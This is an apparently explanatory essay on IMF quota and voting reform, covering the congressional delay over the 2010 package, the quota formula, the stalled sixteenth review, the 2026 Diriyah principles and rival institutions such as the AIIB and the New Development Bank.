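The IMF's 2010 reform passed its vote easily, with the US government in favour, whereas plans for new permanent seats on the Security Council have never come to a vote. But it then took more than five years for enough IMF members to approve the reform at home, and for most of that time the missing approval was from the US Congress. The reform cut the American quota share by less than a third of a percentage point and kept the American veto intact, so it is not obvious why Congress took so long to approve it.

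### What the members agreed

After the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF depended heavily on money borrowed from its members. In the autumn of 2010 the G20, a forum of large economies, backed a plan to make more of this money permanent and to give fast-growing countries a larger say. The Obama administration led the effort and persuaded reluctant Europeans to accept it, as Wade and Vestergaard (2015) recount in *Why is the IMF at an impasse*.

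Total quotas would double, from about SDR 238.5 billion to SDR 477 billion. The IMF bases the value of the SDR on a basket of major currencies, and its *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016) put the new total at about $659 billion. As quotas rose, members would cut back the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a set of credit lines that 38 of them had promised the Fund for emergencies. Wade and Vestergaard point out that the Fund's total resources therefore stayed about the same. But quota money is always available, whereas members had to activate the NAB for up to six months at a time.

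The reform also moved quota shares between countries. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* gives the shares before and after.

| Country | Quota share before | Quota share under the 2010 reform | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.69% | 17.40% | −0.29 |
| China | 4.00% | 6.39% | +2.39 |
| India | 2.44% | 2.75% | +0.31 |
| Brazil | 1.79% | 2.32% | +0.53 |
| Germany | 6.12% | 5.58% | −0.54 |
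| France | 4.51% | 4.23% | −0.28 |

The IMF announced a shift of more than six percentage points of quota share to "dynamic" emerging market and developing countries. The figure is accurate but a little misleading, because much of the shift came from other developing countries. The IMF's (2010) table accompanying the proposal shows the dynamic countries gaining 6.0 points, but all emerging market and developing countries as a group gaining only 2.8. The less dynamic ones must therefore have lost about 3.2 points, more than the rich countries gave up. Saudi Arabia alone lost 0.83 points, more than Germany did. The IMF did protect the poorest members, whose combined share stayed at 3.2 percent.

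In Global Issues' *IMF Criticised for 'Fancy Footwork' over Real Reforms* (2010), Jo Marie Griesgraber, who ran a campaign group for fairer financial rules, called the package a "tribute to European negotiators". She complained that advanced European economies had given up only 1.7 points while South Africa and Nigeria had each lost a quarter of their shares. Voting shares shifted in much the same way once members began paying for their new quotas. Weisbrot and Johnston (2016), in *Voting Share Reform at the IMF*, found that China's gain was the only really significant change.

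The last part of the package concerned the Executive Board, the 24 directors who run the Fund from day to day. The five members with the largest quotas each appointed a director, and the other members elected the remaining 19, most of whom represented groups of countries. Under the reform, members would elect every director, and the advanced European countries promised to give up two of the eight or nine seats they controlled. An appointed director could represent only one country, so ending appointments would make it easier for European countries to share seats later.

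Ending the appointment of directors also spared Britain and France an awkward choice over which of them would lose the right to appoint one. They had equal quotas and each appointed a director, but China's rise to third place would push one of them out of the top five.

### Who was late?

The IMF's governors backed the reform with 95.32 percent of the voting power in a vote that closed on 15 December 2010 (IMF, 2010). Members promised to do their best to finish the domestic approvals by October 2012. The amendment creating an all-elected Board needed the usual 85 percent of the votes, so it could not pass without the United States, which held 16.75 percent.

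Other governments were also slow at first. The IMF (2011) reported that, a year after the vote, only 38 members with 30.08 percent of the votes had accepted the amendment. American approval would have raised that to 47 percent, still far short of the share required. A later IMF progress report listed acceptances from 129 members with 70.2 percent. With that much support, American acceptance alone would have been enough. By January 2015 the other members had reached 77.1 percent.

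Congress caused only part of the American delay. The Obama administration spent the first two years trying to get legislation introduced, but it did not include a formal request in its budget until 2013, after the target date had passed. Wade and Vestergaard take this as a sign that the Treasury gave the IMF little priority. The next two budgets repeated the request.

The administration then tried to attach the reform to bills that Congress had to pass anyway. The Washington Times (2014) reported that most leaders of both parties had agreed in 2013 to include it in a spending bill, but the $1.1 trillion bill that passed in January 2014 left it out. Two months later, after Russia had seized Crimea, the administration tried again with a bill to aid Ukraine. Its argument was unusually good this time, because the reform would have let Ukraine borrow about 50 percent more from the IMF. According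 to Truthout's *US Blasted on Failure to Ratify IMF Reforms*, the Democratic-led Senate approved attaching the reform, but the Republican leaders of the House rejected it. Congress passed the aid without the reform.

In April 2014 the IMF's ministerial committee responded by naming the United States in its statement, which it had previously avoided doing, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Developing countries seek new path for Fund governance reform* (2014). Another attempt, in the spending bill of December 2014, also failed. Jacob Lew, the Treasury secretary, later said he had held hundreds of conversations with congressional leaders. *Strengthened IMF benefits U.S. and world* counted half a dozen bills to which supporters had attached the measure.

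### Why Congress held out

According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015), the reform would leave the total US commitment unchanged, because the US quota would rise by $56.7 billion and the US commitment to the NAB would fall by the same amount. The United States would also keep its veto.

Opponents had a reasonable point about control, however. The IMF could activate the NAB only if members with 85 percent of its commitments agreed, so the United States, which had promised about a fifth of the money, could block activation. The Executive Board, by contrast, can lend quota money by a simple majority. Roberts (2015) raised the issue of control in *IMF Reformers Hold Congress in Contempt*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Roberts called some of the changes to voting rights useful, but objected that the package would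 reduce American control over tens of billions of dollars reserved for emergencies. Roberts argued that future presidents would no longer be able to stop bailouts of countries such as Greece whose governments had spent too much.

Roberts was right that the United States would lose some control, but overstated how much it had. Once members had activated the NAB, the Board could lend that money by a simple majority too. An American president could therefore refuse to activate the credit lines for any borrower, but could not veto an individual loan to Greece. By the spring of 2014, members had renewed the activation for seven periods in a row.

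Opponents also argued that the IMF already had enough to lend, about $1.28 trillion including borrowed resources, and that Europe was rich enough to rescue its own members. The IMF's existing resources were a fair reason to doubt that it needed larger quotas. The argument about Europe was an objection to the IMF's lending there, which the reform would not have expanded much because most of the new quota money replaced credit lines. The transfer from credit lines to quotas might also have cost money. When Congress approved about $108 billion in new IMF commitments in 2009, its budget office required it to set aside $5 billion against possible losses.

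Some critics doubted that China and other emerging economies shared American views on free markets, and didn't want to give them more influence. Supporters replied that excluding these countries would only encourage them to build rival institutions. Neither side could prove its case in advance, but with 6.4 percent of the quotas, China could hardly rewrite the Fund's policies.

These arguments probably mattered less than the politics. Most Republicans disliked the IMF, and many did not want to give President Obama anything. Wade and Vestergaard, who are scathing about both attitudes, add that the IMF had "zero salience" with American voters. Members of Congress could therefore block the reform without losing support at home, or ask the Treasury for something in return for backing it. American officials bore the embarrassment of hearing complaints from China, India and Brazil at G20 meetings.

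Senators in 1965 had reason to fear what African and Asian states might do if the Senate rejected the Security Council's enlargement, but nobody could make a comparable threat against the House over the IMF reform in 2014.

### Separating the quotas from the Board amendment

The other members might have gone ahead with most of the reform if the governors had not tied its parts together. The IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* sets out three conditions for the quota increases: members with at least 70 percent of total quotas had to consent to their own increases, the Board amendment had to enter into force, and an earlier amendment on basic votes had to enter into force, which it did in 2011. By March 2015, 163 members with 80.17 percent of the quotas had consented, so the only condition left was the Board amendment, which could not pass without the United States.

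The quotas themselves didn't require this link, but Wade and Vestergaard report that American negotiators insisted on it in 2010 for two reasons. They wanted to be able to hold up the quota increase if the Europeans were slow to give up their chairs. They also wanted to stop other members' quotas from rising before Congress had approved the American increase, because that would have cost the United States its veto.

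The loss would have been large. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* gives the American increase as SDR 40.87 billion, which took the quota from about SDR 42.12 billion to SDR 82.99 billion. If every other member had paid for its increase and the United States had not, total quotas would have been SDR 40.87 billion below the planned 477 billion, and the American share would have been:

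42.12 / (477 − 40.87) = 9.7 percent

Guido Mantega, Brazil's finance minister, proposed in April 2014 that members separate the quota increase from the move to an all-elected Executive Board "regardless of what happens in the US Congress". A year later, *How to reform the IMF now*, by Paulo Nogueira Batista, Brazil's former representative on the Board, and Hector Torres, explained how this could work. The Executive Board would recommend the separation by a simple majority, and the Board of Governors would then have to approve it with 85 percent of the votes. Members willing to pay could take up their new quotas at once, while the all-elected Board would wait for Congress.

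This plan needed the Obama administration's vote but not an act of Congress, because the United States would not be changing its own quota or accepting an amendment. To win that vote, Batista and Torres suggested that, until the American quota rose, the governors promise not to consider any decision requiring an 85 percent majority without American consent. Congress could restore the formal veto at any time by approving the quota increase, so it would have a reason to act quickly.

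Wade and Vestergaard thought the proposal would serve almost everyone's interests. But IMF directors and staff told them that the United States would never exchange a legal veto for a gentlemen's agreement. A simple majority on the Board could cancel the promise, and the other members could then amend the treaty over American objections. A guarantee as secure as the veto would probably have required a treaty amendment, which the administration could not accept without Congress's approval.

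The danger was smaller than it sounds, because even with its share at its lowest, the United States could have blocked an amendment with Japan's help. The two would still have held nearly 16 percent of the votes. But no administration would have wanted to explain that to the public, and this one was still trying to bargain with Congress. The administration never took a public position on the plan. Bretton Woods Project's *Developing countries seek to bypass stalled IMF and World Bank reform* (2015) notes that the IMF did not discuss the plan in its policy papers on ways forward, although Wade and Vestergaard mention a secret staff paper that did.

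The IMF looked instead for smaller steps, and in January 2015 its Board asked for a plan by the end of June (IMF 2015). The most likely step was an ad hoc quota increase for a few of the most under-represented countries, such as China and India. Members had agreed to ad hoc increases before, but many directors feared that even a small deal would let Washington treat the 2010 reform as less urgent. In June the Board decided it needed more time to reach a consensus, and the IMF announced a new deadline of mid-December (IMF 2015). These efforts put only modest pressure on Congress, because an ad hoc increase also needed 85 percent of the votes and therefore the US administration's support.

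The 2010 link protected the American veto from the other members, as the administration had wanted, but in doing so it also gave Congress control over quota increases that American law did not otherwise require Congress to approve.

### What Congress got for its approval

Congress approved the reform on 18 December 2015, as part of another $1.1 trillion spending bill. President Obama signed it the same day, according to Gulf Times' *Congress approves IMF change in favour of emerging markets*. The Board amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, and the quota increases took effect as members paid for them over the next few weeks.

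The amendment entered into force five years and six weeks after the governors' vote, a little over three years later than the October 2012 target.

It is hard to know why Congress relented when it did. Several American allies joined China's new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015. Lew thought the deadlock had helped China recruit members, and this gave supporters of the reform a better argument. Congress also attached conditions that addressed some of the opponents' complaints.

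The most important condition concerned an exception to the IMF's lending rules, created in 2010 for Greece. The rules normally barred very large loans to a country whose debts looked unsustainable, but the exception allowed them when refusing to lend might spread a crisis to other countries. Congress would not let the money move from the NAB to the American quota until the Treasury certified that it had taken "all necessary steps" to seek an end to this "systemic exemption".

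Congress also set the remaining American contribution to the NAB to expire in December 2022 unless lawmakers voted to renew it. The American director at the IMF had to consult Congress before approving very large loans, and the Treasury had to justify those loans in writing and analyze whether the borrower could carry its debts. The Treasury also had to report every year on the Fund's lending.

The Center for Global Development's *For the IMF Package in the Omnibus Budget, a Sigh of Relief* (2015) judged these terms manageable and far less harmful than the five years of inaction had been. It noted that Congress had left the Treasury room to negotiate a replacement for the exemption. IMF staff already wanted to drop the exemption, and many other members seemed to agree, so the administration probably gave up little by conceding. In January 2016 the Executive Board approved changes to its rules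 on exceptionally large loans, according to an IMF press release cited in *After Lengthy Delay, Congress Approves IMF Governance Reforms* (2016). The opponents in Congress had used their power over other countries' quotas to change how the IMF lends.

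## Why do IMF quotas still not match the world economy?

IMF members last agreed to change their quota shares in 2010. They have completed two general reviews of quotas since then. The first ended with no increase, and the second with an increase that would leave every member's share unchanged.

Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025) calculate in *A Challenging Imperative* that emerging and developing countries account for 60 percent of world output but only 40 percent of IMF votes. China produces over 18 percent of world output and has 6.08 percent of the votes, slightly fewer than Japan, which produces 3.5 percent of output. These figures measure output at *purchasing-power parity* (PPP), which values the same haircut equally in every country. Poorer countries, where haircuts are cheap, therefore look larger than they do at market exchange rates.

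### What the formula would give each member

Since 2008 the IMF has had an agreed formula, which replaced the descendants of Mikesell's 1943 version. It turns economic data into a *calculated quota share* for each member, as distinct from the share the member actually holds:

calculated share = (0.50*Y* + 0.30*O* + 0.15*V* + 0.05*R*)⁰·⁹⁵ × *K*

*Y* = 0.60 × GDP at market rates + 0.40 × GDP at PPP

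Each variable is the member's percentage of the world total. GDP is an average over three years. Openness (*O*) is the sum of the payments a country makes and receives for goods, services, income and transfers. Variability (*V*) measures how much its receipts and capital flows swing around their trend, and *R* is its official reserves. The power of 0.95 shrinks large shares slightly relative to small ones, and *K* rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. The IMF updates the data every year, but with a lag, so the September 2025 update runs only to 2023 (IMF, 2025).

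China has about 17 percent of world GDP at market rates and about 18 percent at PPP, so:

*Y* = 0.60 × 17 + 0.40 × 18 = 17.4 percent

GDP carries half the weight, which gives China 8.7 points before the rescaling. That is already more than the 6.4 percent it holds, and China also has a lot of trade and very large reserves. Colodenco and colleagues find that if members redistributed all quotas strictly by the formula, China would have 13.84 percent of the votes. Since basic votes make up 5.5 percent of all votes and members share them equally, one can convert this into a quota share:

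(13.84 − 0.03) / 0.945 = 14.6 percent

The same conversion gives the United States a calculated share of 14.8 percent, compared with the 17.4 percent it holds. The two countries' calculated shares are nearly equal.

Belgium, by contrast, is a small European country with a large quota share, 1.35 percent. Its share of world GDP is about 0.6 percent at market rates and a little under 0.5 percent at PPP, so the GDP half of the formula gives it only about 0.27 points. But Belgium trades far more than most countries of its size, and its share of cross-border payments is roughly 1.7 percent. Openness therefore adds about 0.51 points, nearly twice as much as GDP. If Belgium's share of variability is about the same as its share of openness, that adds 0.26, and its modest reserves add 0.01. The total is 1.05, which the compression would raise to about 1.1 percent.

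Belgium's quota share is somewhat larger than the formula would give it, and about two and a half times what GDP alone would give it. Much of Europe's weight in the IMF would remain even if members followed the formula exactly.

### Who gains from each variable

The United States has about 26 percent of world GDP at market rates but only about 15 percent at PPP, while India has about 3.5 percent at market rates and about 8 percent at PPP. So the 60–40 split between the two measures makes a difference of several percentage points for some members. China has less at stake in the split than the United States or India because its two figures are close together.

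Openness is the most disputed variable. It counts gross flows, so if a Belgian factory imports an engine, puts it in a car and exports the car, the engine counts twice. Colodenco and colleagues argue that this double counting favours advanced economies. Openness also includes trade between Belgium and Germany, but not trade between two Chinese provinces or two American states. Defenders of the variable argue that the IMF exists to deal with payments between countries, so an economy that depends on those payments has more at stake in the IMF's decisions.

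Variability is supposed to indicate which members might need to borrow, but it does so poorly. The formula measures swings by their monetary value and then takes each country's share of the world total, so a large financial centre scores far higher than a fragile exporter of one crop. A collapse in Malawi's exports could ruin its economy but barely raise its score. Reserves help countries with large foreign currency holdings, such as China, Japan and Switzerland, but only slightly, because reserves have a weight of just 5 percent.

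The compression helps small members only slightly. If one country's share is 100 times another's before compression, it is still about 79 times as large afterwards (100⁰·⁹⁵ ≈ 79).

Colodenco and colleagues find that the poorest countries would therefore lose quota share under a strict use of the formula, and that sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Central Asia would all lose voting power. China would gain the most. Developing countries agree that the IMF under-represents them as a group, but governments such as Zambia's and Argentina's have little reason to demand strict use of the existing formula.

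### Why members don't have to follow it

The IMF's treaty doesn't require members to apply a formula. The governors can adopt any distribution that wins the usual 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has enough votes to veto one. Colodenco and colleagues quote Paulo Nogueira Batista, the former Brazilian director at the Fund, as saying that "veto power is used to protect veto power." Strictly applying the formula would cut the American voting share to 13.99 percent and end the American veto, so the United States would block it.

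Their own proposals take this as given. They call a reform politically feasible if the United States and the euro area keep their ability to block decisions and China does not gain one. Both of their formulas would raise the weight of GDP to 85 percent and compress shares more strongly, with exponents of 0.903 and 0.905. The first would keep variability and drop openness and reserves. The second would halve the weight of openness and drop variability.

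Those exponents have no obvious economic meaning, but they help hold down the largest shares, particularly China's, which a formula based mainly on GDP would push close to or above 15 percent of the votes. Mikesell, too, had to find a formula whose results his superiors could accept. This seems hard to avoid, because the countries judging a new formula will look first at what it gives them.

### How a quota increase moves shares

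Members rarely reduce anyone's existing quota. They change shares by distributing new quota unevenly. New quota can be distributed in three ways. An *equiproportional* increase raises every quota by the same percentage, a *selective* increase is distributed according to calculated shares, and an *ad hoc* increase goes to particular members that the others agree are under-represented.

Only the last two move anything. Suppose total quotas rise by half and all the new quota follows the formula. China would then have:

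(6.4 + 0.5 × 14.6) / 1.5 = 9.1 percent

That closes a third of the gap between China's actual quota share and its calculated share. A fully selective increase of size *g* closes *g*/(1 + *g*) of every member's gap, so even doubling total quotas this way would close only half.

| Distribution of a 50% increase | United States | China | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 17.4% | 6.4% | 1.35% |
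| Equiproportional | 17.4% | 6.4% | 1.35% |
| Half equiproportional, half selective | 17.0% | 7.8% | 1.31% |
| Fully selective | 16.5% | 9.1% | 1.27% |
| Calculated share | 14.8% | 14.6% | about 1.1% |

The United States could accept one fully selective increase of this size and keep its veto, with about 15.7 percent of the votes. If calculated shares stayed as they are, a second increase would leave it with 15.1 percent, and a third would take it below 15 percent and end its veto. The United States could therefore keep its veto after a large first step toward the formula, but not if quotas followed the formula all the way.

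Members have raised some quotas more than others before. In 2006 they agreed to ad hoc increases for China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, which they considered the most clearly under-represented, and China's share rose from 2.98 to 3.72 percent. In 2008 they adopted the current formula and ad hoc increases for 54 members. That package took effect in 2011 and brought China's share to 4 percent. The 2010 reform added another 2.4 percentage points to China's share.

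Quota shares stopped shifting with the fifteenth review, which closed in February 2020 without an increase. IMF staff had argued for an increase that would at least maintain the Fund's lending capacity, but the Trump administration thought the Fund had enough money and opposed any increase. During the review, staff also reported that data up to 2016 slightly lowered the calculated share of emerging and developing countries as a group, the first such fall since 2008.

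Members instead agreed to double the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), the emergency credit lines that the 2010 reform had cut back. Lending to the IMF brings no votes. Japan, for example, provides 18.39 percent of the NAB but holds 6.47 percent of the quotas. When the IMF grows by borrowing, countries that want a larger quota share lose their best chance to bargain for it.

### The increase that was supposed to be easy

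In December 2023 the governors concluded the sixteenth review by approving a 50 percent increase in every member's quota. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, puts the rise in total quotas at roughly SDR 239 billion, from SDR 476 billion to SDR 715 billion. Much of this would replace borrowed money, and the Fund's lending capacity would stay about the same.

Context.ph reports that, by the IMF's account, many members would have supported moving shares at the same time as the quota increase. They settled for a promise that the Executive Board would work out possible approaches to realignment by June 2025, including a new formula, for use in the seventeenth review. Tran (2024) observed in *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform* that this left the harder problem unresolved. Colodenco and colleagues say that every other increase in recent history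 had come with some redistribution.

This increase has not taken effect either, even though no member would lose any share. The IMF reported that by 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of the quotas had consented, including China, India, Japan, Germany and Britain. That was short of the required 85 percent, which the other members cannot reach without the United States.

A second condition is that lenders with 90 percent of the NAB must agree to shrink it. By the same date, 38 of the 40 had agreed, but they held only 83.90 percent. Only the United States and Finland had not agreed, and Finland's share is tiny, so the American government also controls this condition.

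The original deadline for consent was 15 November 2024, but the Board has extended it four times, by six months each time, most recently to 15 November 2026. An extension needs only a simple majority of the votes cast on the Board, and no member loses anything by it. Two members had still not accepted their increases from the 2010 reform by late 2025, and the Board keeps that offer open too.

The Board very probably granted a fifth extension last month, since the alternative was to abandon an increase that nearly every member supports. The IMF can be slow to publish these decisions. Its paper on the November 2024 extension came out in March 2025.

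The delay has also caused the Fund fairly little difficulty. Most of the governments and central banks that lend to it under bilateral agreements have extended their loans until the quota increase takes effect. By October 2025 these extensions covered SDR 122.6 billion, and the lenders that had not yet extended their loans had reduced the IMF's lending capacity by only about 2 percent. IMF staff could accurately report that the Fund had adequate resources, which gave Congress little reason to hurry.

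### Congress and the next review

Congress left the increase out of its spending legislation in early 2026, even though the Treasury wanted it. Some Republicans worry about what China might gain later. Mark Sobel, a former US Treasury official, answered similar criticism from the Wall Street Journal in June. In Traders Union's *Quota agreement limits China to 6 percent IMF share despite stronger GDP*, Sobel argues that passing the deal would not help China, because it keeps China's share at about 6 percent even though China accounts for more than 16 percent of the world economy.

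Sobel is right about this increase, but the Republicans are worried about the next one, and that worry has some merit. The 2023 package came with a promise to revisit shares. Because an increase in another member's quota needs no act of Congress, a future administration could vote for an ad hoc increase for China. Legislators who want to prevent that have more leverage while the Treasury still needs something from them.

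The case against using that leverage is that it also blocks a deal very favourable to the United States. American governments have wanted the IMF to be financed by quotas and China's share to be held down, and the sixteenth review would achieve both.

Ministers on the IMF's steering committee have also scaled back what they promised for the next review. In October 2024 they still expected possible approaches to realignment by June 2025, "including through a new quota formula" (IMF, 2024). Six months later they had postponed the work until spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles (Bretton Woods Project, 2025).

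### The Diriyah Guiding Principles

The principles are named after a town on the edge of Riyadh, and Saudi Arabia's finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, chairs the committee. Members adopted them unanimously in April 2026, according to The NewsMarket. The IMF (2026) published the text, a preamble and eight clauses, that month. In the preamble, members acknowledge that they disagree about whether the 2008 formula still works and that they have agreed to develop a new one.

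The first clause commits members to a "strong, quota-based, and adequately resourced" Fund, which favours permanent quotas over borrowing but gives no amounts. The second links members' voice in the IMF to their responsibilities, including "effective support" for it, and could justify giving more quota to countries that lend voluntarily. In an earlier review, the IMF's *Quotas* simulated a reform that distributed a 5 percent portion according to voluntary lending. Such a rule would help Japan, whose quota share already exceeds its share of world output.

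Clause three lists the aims of reform, among them legitimacy, representativeness, financial soundness and efficient decisions. The list is broad enough that any government could find its own position in it. Clause four is more restrictive. It requires reforms to be "gradual" and "widely acceptable", and keeps decisions within the IMF's own governing bodies. Colodenco and colleagues had urged developing countries to build pressure through the G20 and the United Nations. They still can, but other members can now answer that the matter belongs within the IMF. "Widely acceptable" is also close to the phrase that has caused much trouble in the Security Council talks, although at the IMF a vote of 85 percent decides whether a reform meets that standard.

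The fifth clause, on quotas, matters most. Under it, changes in shares should reduce "representation gaps", protect the poorest members and happen regularly. Formulas should guide the changes "in conjunction with other considerations deemed relevant by the membership", so even a new formula would not bind anyone. Members should also avoid "excessive change", up or down, in any country's share in a single review.

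Clause six makes the Executive Board of 2025 the baseline for any later change in its size or make-up. This protects the seat that sub-Saharan Africa received in 2024, but it also helps European countries defend their own seats. Clause seven calls for an open and merit-based choice of managing director. Members have endorsed open selection for years, but every managing director since 1946 has been European.

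Under the last clause, all members should carry out completed reviews "in a timely manner". This is obviously aimed at the one member whose delay was holding up the sixteenth review. But the clause sets no deadline or penalty, and the Bretton Woods Project (2026) noted that the United States endorsed guidance for the seventeenth review without having ratified the sixteenth.

### How much change is excessive?

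The principles do not define "excessive change". China's gap is 8.2 points, and the most it has gained in one reform is 2.4 points, in 2010. If members treated that as the limit, China would need four reviews to reach its present calculated share. If the seventeenth review finishes when due, in December 2028, and others follow every five years, the fourth of these would finish in 2043. At one point per review, China would need nine reviews, the last finishing in 2068. Even the fully selective 50 percent increase in the table would slightly exceed the 2.4-point limit, since it would give China 2.7 points.

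A limit could also be a percentage of a member's own share instead of a number of points. A limit of 25 percent would let China gain 1.6 points in a review but let the United States lose more than four, easily enough to end its veto. A limit of one point would protect the United States much better, so Washington will presumably want points if members ever negotiate a definition.

There is a decent case for some rule of this kind. The data can shift unexpectedly, as they did in 2016. Governments that would fight one large loss may also accept a series of small ones, which is roughly how Britain's share fell after 1944.

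But small steps add up only if members take them. The fifth clause asks for regular as well as gradual adjustment, yet members face no consequences if a review ends with no change. The fifteenth and sixteenth reviews changed no member's share. A rule that limits change without requiring a minimum will mostly restrain the countries that are waiting for a larger share.

The protections also leave little room for a deal. The United States can give up only a little of its share before it loses its veto, and clause five protects the poorest members. So nearly all of China's gain would have to come from Europe, Japan and the better-off developing countries, which together have more than enough votes to block it.

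### The October 2026 meetings

In Bangkok in October, ministers focused much of their attention on wars and energy prices. Lawder (2026) reports in *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* that the United States also pressed the others to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in their joint statement, and that they compromised on "advanced intelligence technologies".

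The clearest sign of American policy on quotas came from a statement by the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, summarised in *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Bessent said the administration was still working to get the sixteenth review through Congress. He said the IMF has sufficient resources now and that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more. He also said any realignment should use a new formula and reflect members' positions in the world economy.

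Together, these positions would allow the seventeenth review to end like the fifteenth. If quota increases depend on need and the Fund needs no more resources, there is no new quota to distribute and shares stay the same. In April, the G-24 (2026), a group of developing countries, had interpreted the same principles as a reason for "timely and meaningful progress" on the seventeenth review.

The United States may still be sincere in its interest in a new formula, since one based on GDP at market rates could justify a larger share than it holds. European countries would lose most, because much of their calculated share comes from openness. But China has about 17 percent of world GDP at market rates, enough for its own veto unless the formula compressed its share, and the United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese veto.

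The Fund's finances could put more pressure on members after 2027. By October 2025, 36 lenders had extended their bilateral loans, but 29 of them had done so only until the quota increase takes effect or until 31 December 2027, whichever comes first. If Congress has not acted by then, those governments will have to extend the loans again or let the IMF's lending capacity fall.

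## What can under-represented states do while they wait?

A government that wants a larger share can keep negotiating or, if it has an alternative, take its money and business elsewhere and hope that the other members give way. The IMF's critics have spent more than a decade building alternatives, but the Security Council's critics have very few.

### When leaving is a credible threat

In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy explains institutional change by members' outside options. He compares international institutions to firms, which have to keep their customers happy when they have many competitors. An institution's leading members can leave the old shares alone if nothing could replace it, but if other bodies could do its work, they have to accommodate dissatisfied members or lose them.

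Development aid has many possible suppliers, since a government can give through its own agency, a regional bank or a charity, but crisis lending has few. A crisis lender has to monitor financial systems all over the world, find large sums at short notice and take the blame for unpopular conditions. Lipscy argues that these demands favour a single body with nearly universal membership. Shares should therefore change faster in the World Bank than in the IMF.

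The World Bank and the IMF compare unusually well because they came out of the same conference and have almost the same members. Lipscy (2015), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, also treats their internal rules as identical, so any difference in how their shares moved should come from the work they do. The outcomes differed, as the theory predicts. Japan began campaigning for more votes in both bodies in the early 1980s and threatened to withhold money if it failed. It became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but at the IMF it had to wait for a quota review that members agreed on in 1990, and then only tied with Germany for second place.

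In 1997, during the Asian financial crisis, Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund as an alternative to the IMF for crisis lending. The United States and the IMF opposed the idea, and Japan dropped it within months.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the rules differ. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, note that issuing new World Bank shares takes 75 percent of the votes, compared with 85 percent for new IMF quotas, so the United States can't block a share issue alone. But when the World Bank raises capital, any shareholder can insist on keeping its percentage, a right that IMF members lack. World Bank shares also don't affect how much a country can borrow, so members may care less about losing some of their shareholding. With only two institutions to compare, it is hard to separate the effects of these differences from the effect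 of outside options.

The record since 2008 fits the theory less well. China became the world's largest official lender for development projects abroad, so by that theory it should have won votes much more easily at the World Bank than at the IMF. By Vestergaard and Wade's figures, its share of World Bank votes rose from 2.78 percent before 2008 to 5.71 percent after a 2018 reform, still less than its 6.08 percent at the IMF. Their earlier paper, *Still in the woods* (2015), found that developed countries gained votes relative to their share of world GDP in both bodies between 2009 and 2014.

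A good outside option probably helps less when the leading member regards the challenger as a rival. Lipscy may well be right about Japan in the 1980s, but Japan was an American ally. Vestergaard and Wade report that the US government is determined to allow China no more than a marginal increase.

### Threats, offers and arguments

Bernhard Zangl and several co-authors have studied when established powers make concessions, and their earlier work stressed credible threats to undermine an institution. The World Trade Organization is a good example because it decides by consensus. At its 2003 conference in Cancún, Brazil and India led a group of developing countries that rejected the American and European terms on farm trade, and the talks collapsed. Within a year, the United States and the European Union were working out the main compromises with Brazil and India rather than with Japan and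 Canada, as they had before. Blocking worked because the Americans and Europeans wanted a new trade deal, whereas no permanent member of the Security Council needs an enlargement in that way.

Kruck and Zangl (2020) argue in *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts* that threats are only one of four strategies. Most of the cases below come from the collection of historical studies they draw on.

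| Strategy | A case that worked | A case that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening to undermine the institution | China won more even-handed IMF monitoring of rich countries in 2012 | Japan could not get the ban on commercial whaling lifted |
| Offering support in return for status | India accepted nuclear inspections in 2008 and won de facto recognition as a nuclear power | Japan's bid for a permanent Council seat |
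| Shaming the defenders | Brazil's campaign on patents for essential drugs in 2001 | The G4's bid for permanent seats |
| Persuading the defenders | Japan's case against its "unequal treaties" with Western powers in the 19th century | Japan's early legal arguments against the whaling ban |

Threats worked no better than the other strategies. Kruck and Zangl conclude that established powers concede most readily when they have enough in common with the challenger to make a deal but can't count on its support without one. The G4 countries didn't meet the second condition, because everyone assumed they would keep supporting UN peace missions whether or not they got their seats.

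This explanation is plausible but hard to test. The cases are not a random sample, and it is easy to decide after a failure that the two sides' interests were too close together or too far apart.

### The rivals that opened during the IMF delay

While the 2010 reform waited for Congress, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (the BRICS countries) created a development bank and a reserve fund, and China led the creation of a second bank.

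| Body | Treaty signed | Began work | Size | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Development Bank | July 2014 | July 2015 | $100 billion authorised capital, half of it subscribed at the start | 20% for each of the five founders |
| BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement | July 2014 | July 2015 | $100 billion in pledges | China 39.95%; Brazil, India and Russia 18.10% each; South Africa 5.75% |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) | June 2015 | January 2016 | $100 billion capital | China 26.06% at signing |

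The New Development Bank gave its five founders equal votes. *China's Multi-Front Institutional Strategies in International Development Finance* (Wang and Sampson, 2022) reports that each founder's share had fallen only to 19.42 percent after Bangladesh and the United Arab Emirates joined. The founding governments had complained for years about entrenched founding shares, but they entrenched their own in the bank's treaty. The treaty guarantees the five founders at least 55 percent of the votes between them, however many countries join, and caps any other member at 7 percent.

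The AIIB gave China a blocking share. Its most important decisions need a "super majority", which AIIB's securities filing defines as two-thirds of the governors holding at least three-quarters of the votes. Wang and Sampson put China's share at 26.59 percent, so the most that all the other members can muster is:

100 − 26.59 = 73.41 percent

That leaves them 1.59 points short, almost the same margin by which the United States keeps its veto at the IMF. China can block a capital increase, a change in a member's subscription or the appointment of a president, but it cannot choose projects alone. Other governments joined anyway. *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao) recounts that 57 countries became founding members although the United States had publicly opposed the bank and pressed them to stay out. By July 2026, AIIB (2026) counted 111 approved members.

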